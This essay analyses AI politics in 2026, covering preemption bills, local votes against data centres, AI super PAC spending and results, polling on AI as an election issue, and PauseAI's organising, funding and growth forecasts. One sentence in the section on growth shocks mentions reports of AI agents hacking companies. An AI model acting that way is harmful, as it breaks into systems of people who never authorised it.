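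The main proposals of 2026, including the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft, offered federal rules in return for preemption of state laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that Democrats feared Republicans would push a bill through in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. That bill could be the FRONTIER Act or a reported bill from John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though a deal on the latter seemed a long way off. In December, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still expected the patchwork of state laws to survive, although the new Congress might add a federal standard.

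The failed attempts to pass a single national rulebook for AI seem to have strengthened its opponents' bargaining position. The rulebook is one of the industry's main aims, and outside a budget bill it needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats can demand concessions in return for their support. The concessions discussed so far are testing, audits and disclosure. If Democrats demanded a halt to frontier training, the companies would surely prefer to accept the state laws.

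### Data centres

Residents were stopping data centres well before the midterms. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year. The same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge project whose developer wanted the city to annex the site and supply it with water. The developer then went ahead with plans to build on the same land without annexation.

By May 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 9442, would impose a federal moratorium on building AI data centres, but Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse in January.

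*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 41 local measures on data centres were on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026, and that the industry lost 40 of them. According to a Bloomberg headline quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), only one town out of dozens voted in favour. That town was Harwood, North Dakota. The average winning margin was 49 points, or about three votes to one, according to Fortune. Some early reports give lower totals, such as 38 places or "more than 30", probably because counting had not finished.

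The measures differed a good deal in what they did. Ohio had 21 of them, and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five towns there that banned data centres outright, including Piqua and Urbana, and four that banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that want tax breaks, and Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were advisory questions, which did not bind officials.

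Few of the reported motives concerned superintelligence. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports anger over utility bills and pollution, and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. A voter with these worries might not object to a company training a dangerous model in another state.

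These motives also help explain why data-centre campaigns have succeeded while a pause campaign has barely started. Someone who lives beside a proposed site expects to be personally affected by noise, higher bills or a lower house price. She knows who her neighbours are, and a few hundred votes can decide a local measure. Olson's collective action problem is therefore much milder for a data centre than for a risk that all of humanity shares.

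Frontier developers need very large data centres, often of several hundred megawatts, so even the 25-megawatt limits would exclude the sites they want. But forty local votes will do little to slow these developers, because the United States has more than 19,000 towns and cities. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) also summarises a piece by the columnist Casey Newton, who warned that developers can move data centres to other states or countries.

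State governments could do more. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where many data centres are being built, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, as Smith reports, so investors took the results seriously.

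Even a wide moratorium on construction would not be a pause, because companies could continue to train models on the chips they already have and could give frontier training a larger share of them. Their progress also comes from sources other than new buildings. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. That research also needs computing power, so a construction moratorium would probably slow progress somewhat, but nobody has shown by how much.

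### What the AI super PACs spent

The midterms also tested how effective the AI industry's political spending was. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors behind Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, a network backed heavily by Anthropic, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both networks run separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

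Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, identifies a third camp, the AI populists, who mainly object to AI companies' power and try to make the companies' money an embarrassment to candidates. The camp's two main groups are Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead, and Guardrails Alliance, whose funders include teachers' unions and people who work in AI.

Published totals vary because they count different things.

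| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates by AI-focused super PACs, in federal filings up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |

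The $79 million in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The largest figure is from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White attributes about $170 million of it to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the figure from her tracker.

Gage's total combines $27.9 million from the pro-industry side with $44.4 million from safety and populist groups, and Gage gives no separate figure for the populists. The side that wanted regulation therefore spent over 50% more than the industry's super PACs. Much of its money came from Anthropic's executives and staff, so the spending was hardly a grassroots response to AI money. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company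 forbade the use of its donations in elections.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to reporting that Stan cites, and finished with just over $20 million. Recorded spending on candidates accounts for well under half of the difference. Some of the original sum may have been unpaid pledges, and the network also had other costs.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the safety super PACs that supported him. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two opposing networks combined, about 42 per cent of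 their spending on primaries that year.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who got 39 per cent of the vote and told the AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation.

Bores's allies thought the attacks had helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also notes that Leading the Future did not celebrate his defeat. But most little-known candidates poll badly, and Bores also had at least $15 million of friendly spending, so nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of that money. His campaign does show that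 a safety candidate can lose even with about twice the outside money of his attackers.

### Who won the competitive races

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were certain to win. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

A group can build an impressive record by backing candidates in safe seats. White writes that the cryptocurrency industry's main political spending network claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending on safe seats can still make sense for an industry that cares more about access than about who wins. Members of Congress who never needed the money may still remember who gave it, and they will be voting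 on AI bills next year.

Gage lists the competitive or notable races for each group. The populist groups mostly spent against candidates, so a success for them means that their target lost.

| Group | Got the result it wanted | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
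| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California), Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Tomorrow Together | Against Jon Husted (Ohio, Senate), Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan | None |
| Guardrails Alliance | Against Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona) and Jimmy Gomez (California) | None |

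The industry's most expensive general-election loss was in South Carolina. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to the federal filings that Gage used. The winner, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". In Florida the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's candidate won.

Gage credits the populists with 11 successes out of 11. Both groups opposed Husted, so the 11 successes cover only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. If each of those nine had an 80 per cent chance of losing in such a good year for Democrats, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13 per cent of the time without any help from the populists. A national swing moves many races together, so the true chance of all nine losing was probably higher.

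Party explains these results much better than AI does. Guessing that Democrats would win and Republicans would lose would have given the right result in 18 of the table's 20 races. The exceptions are Ricketts, a Republican who beat an independent, and Gomez, a Democrat who lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and took both chambers, and Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

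Sherrod Brown's two most recent Senate races in Ohio offer a rough comparison. He lost his seat in 2024, and the main cryptocurrency super PAC took credit. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep him out, but he won, having called his opponent, Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown had a different opponent and a new campaign issue the second time, but the national mood had also moved a long way towards his party.

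Newsweek's scorecard rates members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans Newsweek counted as defeated, 13 were boosters, and it concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. That does not follow unless the share of boosters was lower among the Republicans who won. If that share was also near 87 per cent, boosters were about as likely to lose as other House Republicans.

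### How much voters cared about AI

In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage, who cites Politico's post-election report. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. These findings may not be independent, because American networks have usually shared one exit poll. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority called data centres "a top issue", which is a stronger claim than the poll question supports.

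Few people choose AI when surveys let them name only one issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October *New York Times*/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their decision. AI tied for 19th place, while 22 per cent named the economy. In battleground states the figure was still below 1 per cent. When Reuters and Ipsos asked instead about the country's most important problem, 3 per cent chose AI.

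These results are compatible because voters in an exit poll can call several issues major factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people called other issues major factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The poll also combined AI and data centres in one question, which makes the answers hard to interpret, because someone angry about her electricity bill and someone afraid of human extinction would both have said yes.

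The smaller figures are more relevant to a legislator who wants to keep her seat. The member of Congress who won by 156,000 votes to 144,000 would have lost if just over 6,000 of her voters had switched to her opponent. If 0.5 per cent of those 300,000 voters put AI first, that is 1,500 people, and some of them would have voted against her already. They could not have removed her alone, but they might have done so together with people for whom AI was one of several reasons to vote against her.

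Brad Carson, who leads Public First, describes politics as putting together small groups of intense voters. Hashim and colleagues add that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, although their committed supporters can swing elections. This suggests that a committed minority could also influence elections over AI, but supporters on those two issues have had decades to organise, and candidates know roughly how they will vote.

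Campaigns treated AI as an election issue. Parties cannot coordinate privately with super PACs, so they publish suggested messages for them online. In almost half of the key battleground House races, the Democrats' suggested messages mentioned AI or data centres. A typical one attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to the Semafor report that Merchant quotes. A super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but most messages seem to have been about money.

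Commentators disagree about how much opposition to AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. CBS found that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. The Republicans are the more informative group because their opposition did not change their vote.

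Hashim and colleagues think AI had a small but real influence on the election because it fed into worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, and this seems the most reasonable judgement. To measure that influence, researchers could compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with Democrats in similar districts who did not, to see which of them outperformed their party's national swing. Until someone does this, the election is useful evidence for nervous legislators that opposing the AI industry is politically safe, but much weaker evidence that supporting a pause wins votes.

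### Why stopping a law is easier than passing one

A bill has to pass every stage to become law, so its opponents need to win at only one. The table shows how many votes are needed if every member votes.

| Aim | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a clause from a budget bill in the Senate | – | 51 | Not needed |
| Stop an ordinary bill | 218 | or 41 | or a veto |
| Pass a pause law | 218 | 60 to end debate | Signature |
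| Pass it over a veto | 290 | 67 | Not needed |

The coalition against preemption in 2025 needed 51 Senate votes on one night. A coalition for a pause would need 60, as well as the support of the House and the president. It would then have to defend the law in court and in every later budget against opponents who could try again each year.

Blocking a measure also requires less agreement than passing one. The opponents of preemption included governors who wanted to keep their powers, musicians who didn't want AI to imitate their voices, and activists who feared human extinction. They could all support deleting the same clause without agreeing on what should replace it. Supporters of a pause have to agree on which models it covers, when it ends and whether medical research is exempt, and each decision may lose some of them.

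Local bans on data centres are new rules, but politically they work more like refusals. A developer usually asks a town for planning permission, water or a tax break, and residents can say no, so a data centre may be blocked without any action in Washington. An AI company does not need anyone's permission to train a model in the United States, so training goes ahead unless the federal government intervenes.

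That difference matters when judging the victories so far, since hardly any of them restricts the companies that build frontier AI.

| Outcome | Legally binding? | Does it slow frontier development? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote of July 2025 | It created no rule, but left state laws in force | No |
| Trump's order of December 2025 | On federal agencies, not on states | No |
| Local data-centre bans | Yes, within each town | Very little, since companies can build elsewhere |
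| Advisory votes in Illinois | No | No |
| Governors' promises of moratoriums | Not yet | Possibly, if large states act |
| H.R. 9442 | No, because Congress has not passed it | It could, by limiting new computing power |

The closest thing to a restraint on frontier AI is therefore a set of promises by governors who take office in January. Keeping those promises would limit construction but would not stop companies from training AI models.

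### Plans for the new Congress

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. If every Democrat voted for a pause, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans.

Democrats can investigate the industry without Republican help. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, points out that control of Congress also lets them block the president's nominees and bargain over spending. Before the election, Casar promised to call the heads of AI companies before Congress, and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked afterwards that the subpoenas would require new forests. Hearings could reveal a lot about the companies' unreleased models. But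 movements have generally had more influence at this stage than on the final vote, so a year of frequent hearings would not mean that a pause was close.

Democrats disagree on what AI legislation to pass. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, and business-friendly members who would ask data centres to compensate their neighbours and would control the pace of advanced AI rather than ban it. Others would start with disclosure rules like those in California and New York, or with limits on features that addict children. Another group has adopted demands from AI safety organisations, such as independent audits and tighter limits on chip exports. A party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford, "There is no plan," though a ban on superintelligence could get serious consideration.

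In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Lori Trahan (2026), the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that voters want AI rules and that her party should not wait for the 2028 election to write them. She has an obvious interest in this interpretation, as do many of the legislators who will vote on her bill.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with tough safety standards, narrower preemption, and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He also thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat may make the president distrust his advisers, and because AI companies may resist less now that they expect a Democratic successor. The forecast about Congress is plausible, but the one about Trump is closer to a guess, given his stated opposition to global controls on AI.

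An approval requirement would give a pause campaign an opportunity like the one opponents of GM crops had in Europe. Campaigners could press the agency or a later president to withhold approval, instead of needing 60 Senate votes for each new restriction. How much this helped would depend on whether companies needed approval before training a model or only before releasing it.

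## Growing the movement and keeping its aim

To turn an approval law into a pause, campaigners would have to press the agency for years, through more than one election and long after news coverage had faded. In mid-2026 PauseAI had only thousands of supporters and volunteers, too few for such a campaign. It has to grow very quickly, and the people who join have to keep wanting a pause once there are enough of them to have influence.

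### Mobilising and organising

In her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguished mobilising from organising, two kinds of work that campaigns often confuse. Mobilising means getting as many people as possible to do one thing, such as join a march or sign a petition. Organising means changing what people are able and willing to do afterwards, by giving them responsibility, training and ties to one another.

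Suppose an AI system causes a blackout and 1,000 people come to a protest after getting an email about it. A campaign that only mobilises will thank them and email them again before the next protest. An organiser phones them that week, asks why they came, and gives some of them a specific job, such as arranging a meeting with their MP and bringing two friends. A few will later run their own meetings and train other people to do the same. Organising takes much more time per person, and the campaign has less to show for it in the first few months.

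Han compared local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. The most active chapters both mobilised and organised, while the least active left nearly everything to a few committed people. She measured how many people took part, not whether they changed any laws. But her findings fit the history of the Tea Party, whose first rallies seem to have mattered mainly because people formed local groups there.

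PauseAI's version is "recursive organising". Da Rui and Fournes say a chapter leader should teach others to do the work and help the best of them become leaders, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement. In a reply to their post, a founder of PauseAI Australia said that without this help, he spent about six hours on his first email to a politician. At his first meeting, a staff member told him that no constituent had ever raised AI, and he left confused and demoralised. The chapter now shares sample emails and offers to send an experienced volunteer to a newcomer's first meeting.

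### Why people join

Most people who join a movement already know somebody in it. In 1980 the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how various religious and political movements recruited members. In the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement, about four in five members had joined through friends, relatives or acquaintances. Hare Krishna was the main exception. Its members lived communally and had cut many of their outside ties, so they had to approach strangers in public places.

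Those figures describe only people who joined. Many people who have a friend in a movement don't join it, so a study also needs to look at them.

In a 1986 study, the sociologist Doug McAdam used the records of Freedom Summer to examine why some supporters of a cause take part and others withdraw. In 1964 civil rights groups recruited hundreds of students, most of them white northerners, to register Black voters in Mississippi. As the project began, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three of its workers. McAdam compared 720 people who went with 239 who withdrew after the organisers had accepted them. Nearly all the applicants believed strongly in the cause, so conviction explained little about who went. Those who went had more friends who were also going, belonged to more organisations and had more experience of activism.

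A pause campaign could therefore convince people that AI might kill them and still fail to get them to a meeting. In later work with Ronnelle Paulsen, McAdam found that a friend's influence depends on whether joining fits how a person already sees herself, and that her other ties may discourage her from joining. A software engineer may have one friend in PauseAI and ten colleagues who find the subject embarrassing. A local group can help by introducing her to other engineers who worry about AI.

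Personal ties probably matter less for easy actions. People don't need a trusted friend's encouragement to send a one-minute email, and most of what PauseAI asks of people is far safer than going to Mississippi in 1964. Da Rui and Fournes accept this, citing Damon Centola's research on "complex contagion", the spread of behaviour that people adopt only after several contacts have encouraged it. They expect advertising and news coverage to spread small actions, and friendships to spread harder ones, such as taking a controversial position in public. If so, a campaign could collect email addresses very quickly but be slow to gain the members it most needs.

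### PauseAI's chapters and money

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat server, and its first protest that May drew a handful of people. Volunteers then set up groups in their own countries. Many of these groups were fragile, and some ended when one or two people became busy or moved away. In Germany, a full-time volunteer now travels to each new city to help local members run their first event, and the national chapter keeps a local group going if its leader leaves.

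By mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer across PauseAI's federation. The strongest chapter was in France, with more than 100 paying members, its own staff and ten local groups started since December 2025. These numbers are small for a group that wants to change the policy of major powers, but PauseAI had spent only about $200,000 a year.

Da Rui and Fournes set out what they could do with more:

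- $300,000 a year would keep the executive team working but would not let it expand.
- $1 million would pay for two more regional organisers, policy and fundraising directors, and new chapters in Asia.
- $3.5 million would pay for five new regional organisers instead of two, the first paid campaigns, and about ten times as much support for chapters.

PauseAI now needs 50 per cent more money than it used to spend just to keep operating, because it has hired professional managers. It was due to run out of money in October 2026, although it was still holding rallies in November. Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement in under two years. That is very optimistic, given that the group had no way to count how many supporters took part until its first email campaign of 2026.

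Newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in. More organisers might solve that problem, though more publicity would not, and this is the best argument in the fundraising appeal.

PauseAI replaced a leadership team of about 20 people with a small executive that answers to a board. National chapters run their own work but must adopt a common charter, mission, set of public positions and code of conduct. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. Local groups pass media requests to their national chapter, which passes the important ones to the global communications director. PauseAI US, which had three employees in mid-2026, is outside this structure.

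### How long growth could take

On 28 February 2026, campaigners marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates 300 at the peak, and reports that Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), one of the group's volunteers remembered "thousands".

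Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, which the group called its largest so far. This figure is less certain, since Mills does not say where the rally took place or who counted.

If both numbers are right, turnout grew by a factor of 3.3 in just under nine months, or about 15 per cent a month. At that rate, turnout doubles every five months, and a rally of 100,000 would be about 33 months away, in September 2029. Small changes in the assumptions would change that date substantially.

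| February count | Kind of growth | Time from November 2026 to 100,000 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Same percentage each month | 33 months | September 2029 |
| 500, the count for the whole day | Same percentage each month | 58 months | September 2031 |
| 150, if half came for PauseAI | Same percentage each month | 21 months | August 2028 |
| 300 | Same number of people each month | 103 years | 2129 |

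Two points are too few to tell which of these curves is right, or whether there is a curve at all. The November rally may have been in another city, with better weather or more notice. Other marches don't fit a smooth trend. Nearly 200 people marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco in March, according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026). Mills also reports that a London march that Pull the Plug organised with Extinction Rebellion drew hundreds on 5 December, two weeks after the PauseAI rally. A comparison of the two London marches would show little growth since February.

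The 33-month estimate is also demanding, since it requires a fivefold increase every year. If a quarter of active members drop out each year, those who started the year would have to bring in about four and a half new active members each, and the newcomers would have to do the same the year after. A group can do this while it is tiny and most of its members' friends have never heard of it, but it gets harder as fewer sympathetic friends are left to recruit.

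A shock could suddenly change how fast the movement grows, and one seems to have done so in September 2026. According to International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. There were also prominent reports of AI agents hacking companies. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that the group had grown fairly steadily for three years, from a first protest of two people, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

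This surge came between the two rallies, so the 15 per cent a month may reflect slow growth followed by one jump. In that case, the next increase would depend mostly on another frightening event. If such an event multiplied turnout by ten, the wait for a crowd of 100,000 would fall from 33 months to about 17.

But at most about one in 20 of the new supporters came to the November rally, even assuming that it was in Britain and that everyone there had joined in September. Han's work would lead us to expect this when a small group suddenly gets a very long mailing list. With enough trained organisers in September, PauseAI might have kept many more of the new supporters.

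On current forecasts, September 2029 would be too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another group, Sentinel, expected superhuman AI around 2028. Transformer points out that the British campaign against the slave trade, from which Miller has taken hope, took 20 years to win its first major law, from 1787 to 1807.

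A rally of 100,000 is an odd target. The nuclear freeze campaign drew up to ten times as many people to New York in 1982 and did not get a freeze. Twenty organised constituents in each of the 435 US House districts, 8,700 people in total, might worry legislators more. A group of 1,000 growing at the same rate would reach that size in about 16 months. But its members would have to be spread across those districts, and PauseAI's chapters are mostly in Europe.

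So steady growth alone will probably not produce a mass constituency before the dates that worry PauseAI most. Its plan makes more sense as preparation for a shock, with enough organisers in place to keep the people who suddenly join. The plan would also make sense if the forecasts turned out to be several years too early, as many forecasts of new technologies have.

### Leicht's objection

Rapid growth is risky because new members may not share the movement's aim. Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. His main argument concerns the movement's aim, but he also worried that the movement would look like fake grassroots support.

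People join a movement because of a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they judge its progress by whether it wins those demands. If the leaders change the demands, members feel betrayed and may split into factions, so a movement can't change its position as quickly as a small group of experts can.

Leicht adds that useful AI policy keeps changing, because the right rule depends on how good Chinese models are, how much computing power companies use to train a model and how much to run it, and which stage of training produces the most dangerous abilities. His example is a movement built around a halt at the level of GPT-4 or at a threshold of 10^25 operations. He thought either demand would already be basically unworkable in 2025. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced a year later, uses the same 10^25 threshold for its temporary pause.

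He thinks that demands which would stay relevant longer, such as disclosure rules or whistleblower protections, are too dull to bring out a crowd. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, by contrast, united people with very different complaints behind one large demand, and won. But they did not stay together for another cause, and the UK Independence Party did badly in the years that followed.

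Success would also be invisible, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall from 10 per cent to 8. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so if seat belts save fewer lives than they hoped, they can show their members the figures and move on to car design or speed limits. Some apparent victories for a pause movement might even make things worse. If companies stopped releasing their best models and used them only internally, supporters might celebrate while the danger grew unnoticed.

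Leicht expects members to drift towards better-known grievances as the leaders struggle to say what safety requires this year. Many people who dislike AI are thinking of their jobs, electricity and water, inequality, or the power of large technology companies. Those concerns are easier to understand and explain, and politicians can do something visible about them. Once members' demands shift, politicians can satisfy the public's wish for "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about the most dangerous systems.

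The London march offers some support for this. Transformer's reporter found that protesters often cited data centres and water use, and that a group of picture-book makers had come because AI was copying their work. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came because of present harms came to support a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. A participant who replied to their post disagreed, remembering people listing their worries at separate tables with no sign that anyone had changed their mind. The participant said the organising groups had agreed before the march to demand a pause, and complained that a PauseAI speaker never mentioned extinction.

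A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. His chapter tries to bring its conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction, which is easier with a few dozen volunteers than with 100,000.

### PauseAI's reply

Da Rui and Fournes agree with Leicht that a movement needs a simple demand and cannot rally behind a long list of policy options. They conclude that it should choose one large demand and keep it. Their demand is a binding international treaty to pause the most advanced general-purpose AI. Fournes also describes this demand as a defence against capture, because a politician who offers something else is plainly not offering a pause. The charter and the code of conduct are meant to stop chapters from drifting, and the central organisation can stop a chapter that does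 from using the movement's name.

Calling for a pause is a good answer to the problem of changing demands, because experts can update the definition of "most capable" while the movement keeps asking for the same thing. PauseAI has already reworded its public statement once for clarity, while insisting that its position was the same. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, but a pause is at least as ambitious, and members can support it without following every argument about thresholds.

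A fixed demand is less helpful when a smaller but useful measure is on offer. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would restrict only AI that builds better AI. If PauseAI's members refused to work for it because it was not a pause, they could lose the one restriction Congress might pass. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They have not yet had to make that kind of change, and Leicht thinks members will not accept it.

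Supporters of the Leave campaign agreed on leaving the EU but not on what leaving meant, and Parliament rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times. Supporters of a pause could similarly disagree about what conditions must be met before it ends.

PauseAI has a partial answer to the problem of invisible success, because its members could see governments sign a treaty and companies stop training new models. They could also count chapters, meetings and votes along the way. They still would not know whether any of this had made the world safer, and no charter can solve that problem.

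The reply is weakest on capture, because a revocable licence works against one chapter that departs from the movement's aim but not against a change in what most members want. If nine large chapters out of 15 decided to campaign mainly about jobs, the centre could expel them and keep its principles, but it would lose most of the constituency it had built. Some of the controls were also incomplete in mid-2026, when PauseAI did not yet own all the web domains and social media accounts its chapters used.

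The licence also doesn't bind PauseAI US, the organisation that most American politicians would meet. One reader of the fundraising post argued that because the two groups share a name, the public will judge them together whatever their legal status. Other movements can also come to dominate the subject simply by being larger, without taking control of PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes list capture as "reversible by design", which is probably true of their organisation but not of public opposition to AI in general.

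PauseAI is also recruiting on one of the grievances that Leicht expects to take over the movement. Its second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", used fear of unemployment to start a conversation about catastrophe. The French chapter collected more than 70 personal testimonies and took on six partner organisations. This is a sensible way to reach people who would never attend a talk about superintelligence. Whether it makes capture more likely depends on how many of them stay to discuss catastrophe, and PauseAI has not published a figure.

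The charter therefore makes PauseAI a more reliable organisation than Leicht expected from a mass movement, but his prediction about the wider public may still come true. Da Rui and Fournes also reply that public anger about AI is growing whether or not they organise it. If PauseAI stayed small to keep its message pure, other groups would still recruit the same angry people, and nobody would be asking them to support a pause. Leicht's objection is a stronger reason to build a mass movement carefully than to avoid building one.

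### Broad coalitions and narrow groups

Pull the Plug starts from harms people can already see. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, founded it in late 2025 with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. It wants citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people, to make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its invitation to the December march, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres, and invited people to join climate, trade union, student and other blocs. It did not mention extinction or a pause.

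Such a coalition could grow much faster than PauseAI because unions and environmental groups already have members. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement had benefited from many kinds of groups using many tactics. Those groups all wanted to limit warming, but Rogers was unsure whether critics of AI could ever agree on a shared goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works in AI, feared that safety campaigners would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the problem.

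Leicht prefers separate groups that each speak for a specific set of people on a subject they know. His model is Encode, which began as a youth organisation and has campaigned for laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Artists could do the same on copyright, and unions on work. These groups are harder to capture because each already has its own cause, and one group's mistakes do less damage to the others. They can still support safety bills, as Encode did with SB 1047.

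The 2025 fight over preemption shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Child-safety groups and musicians helped stop preemption, but Senator Cruz's offer of exceptions for their causes won over Senator Blackburn for a day. A politician can end a narrow group's opposition by meeting its demand, and none of Leicht's groups would have a reason of its own to hold out for a halt to frontier training.

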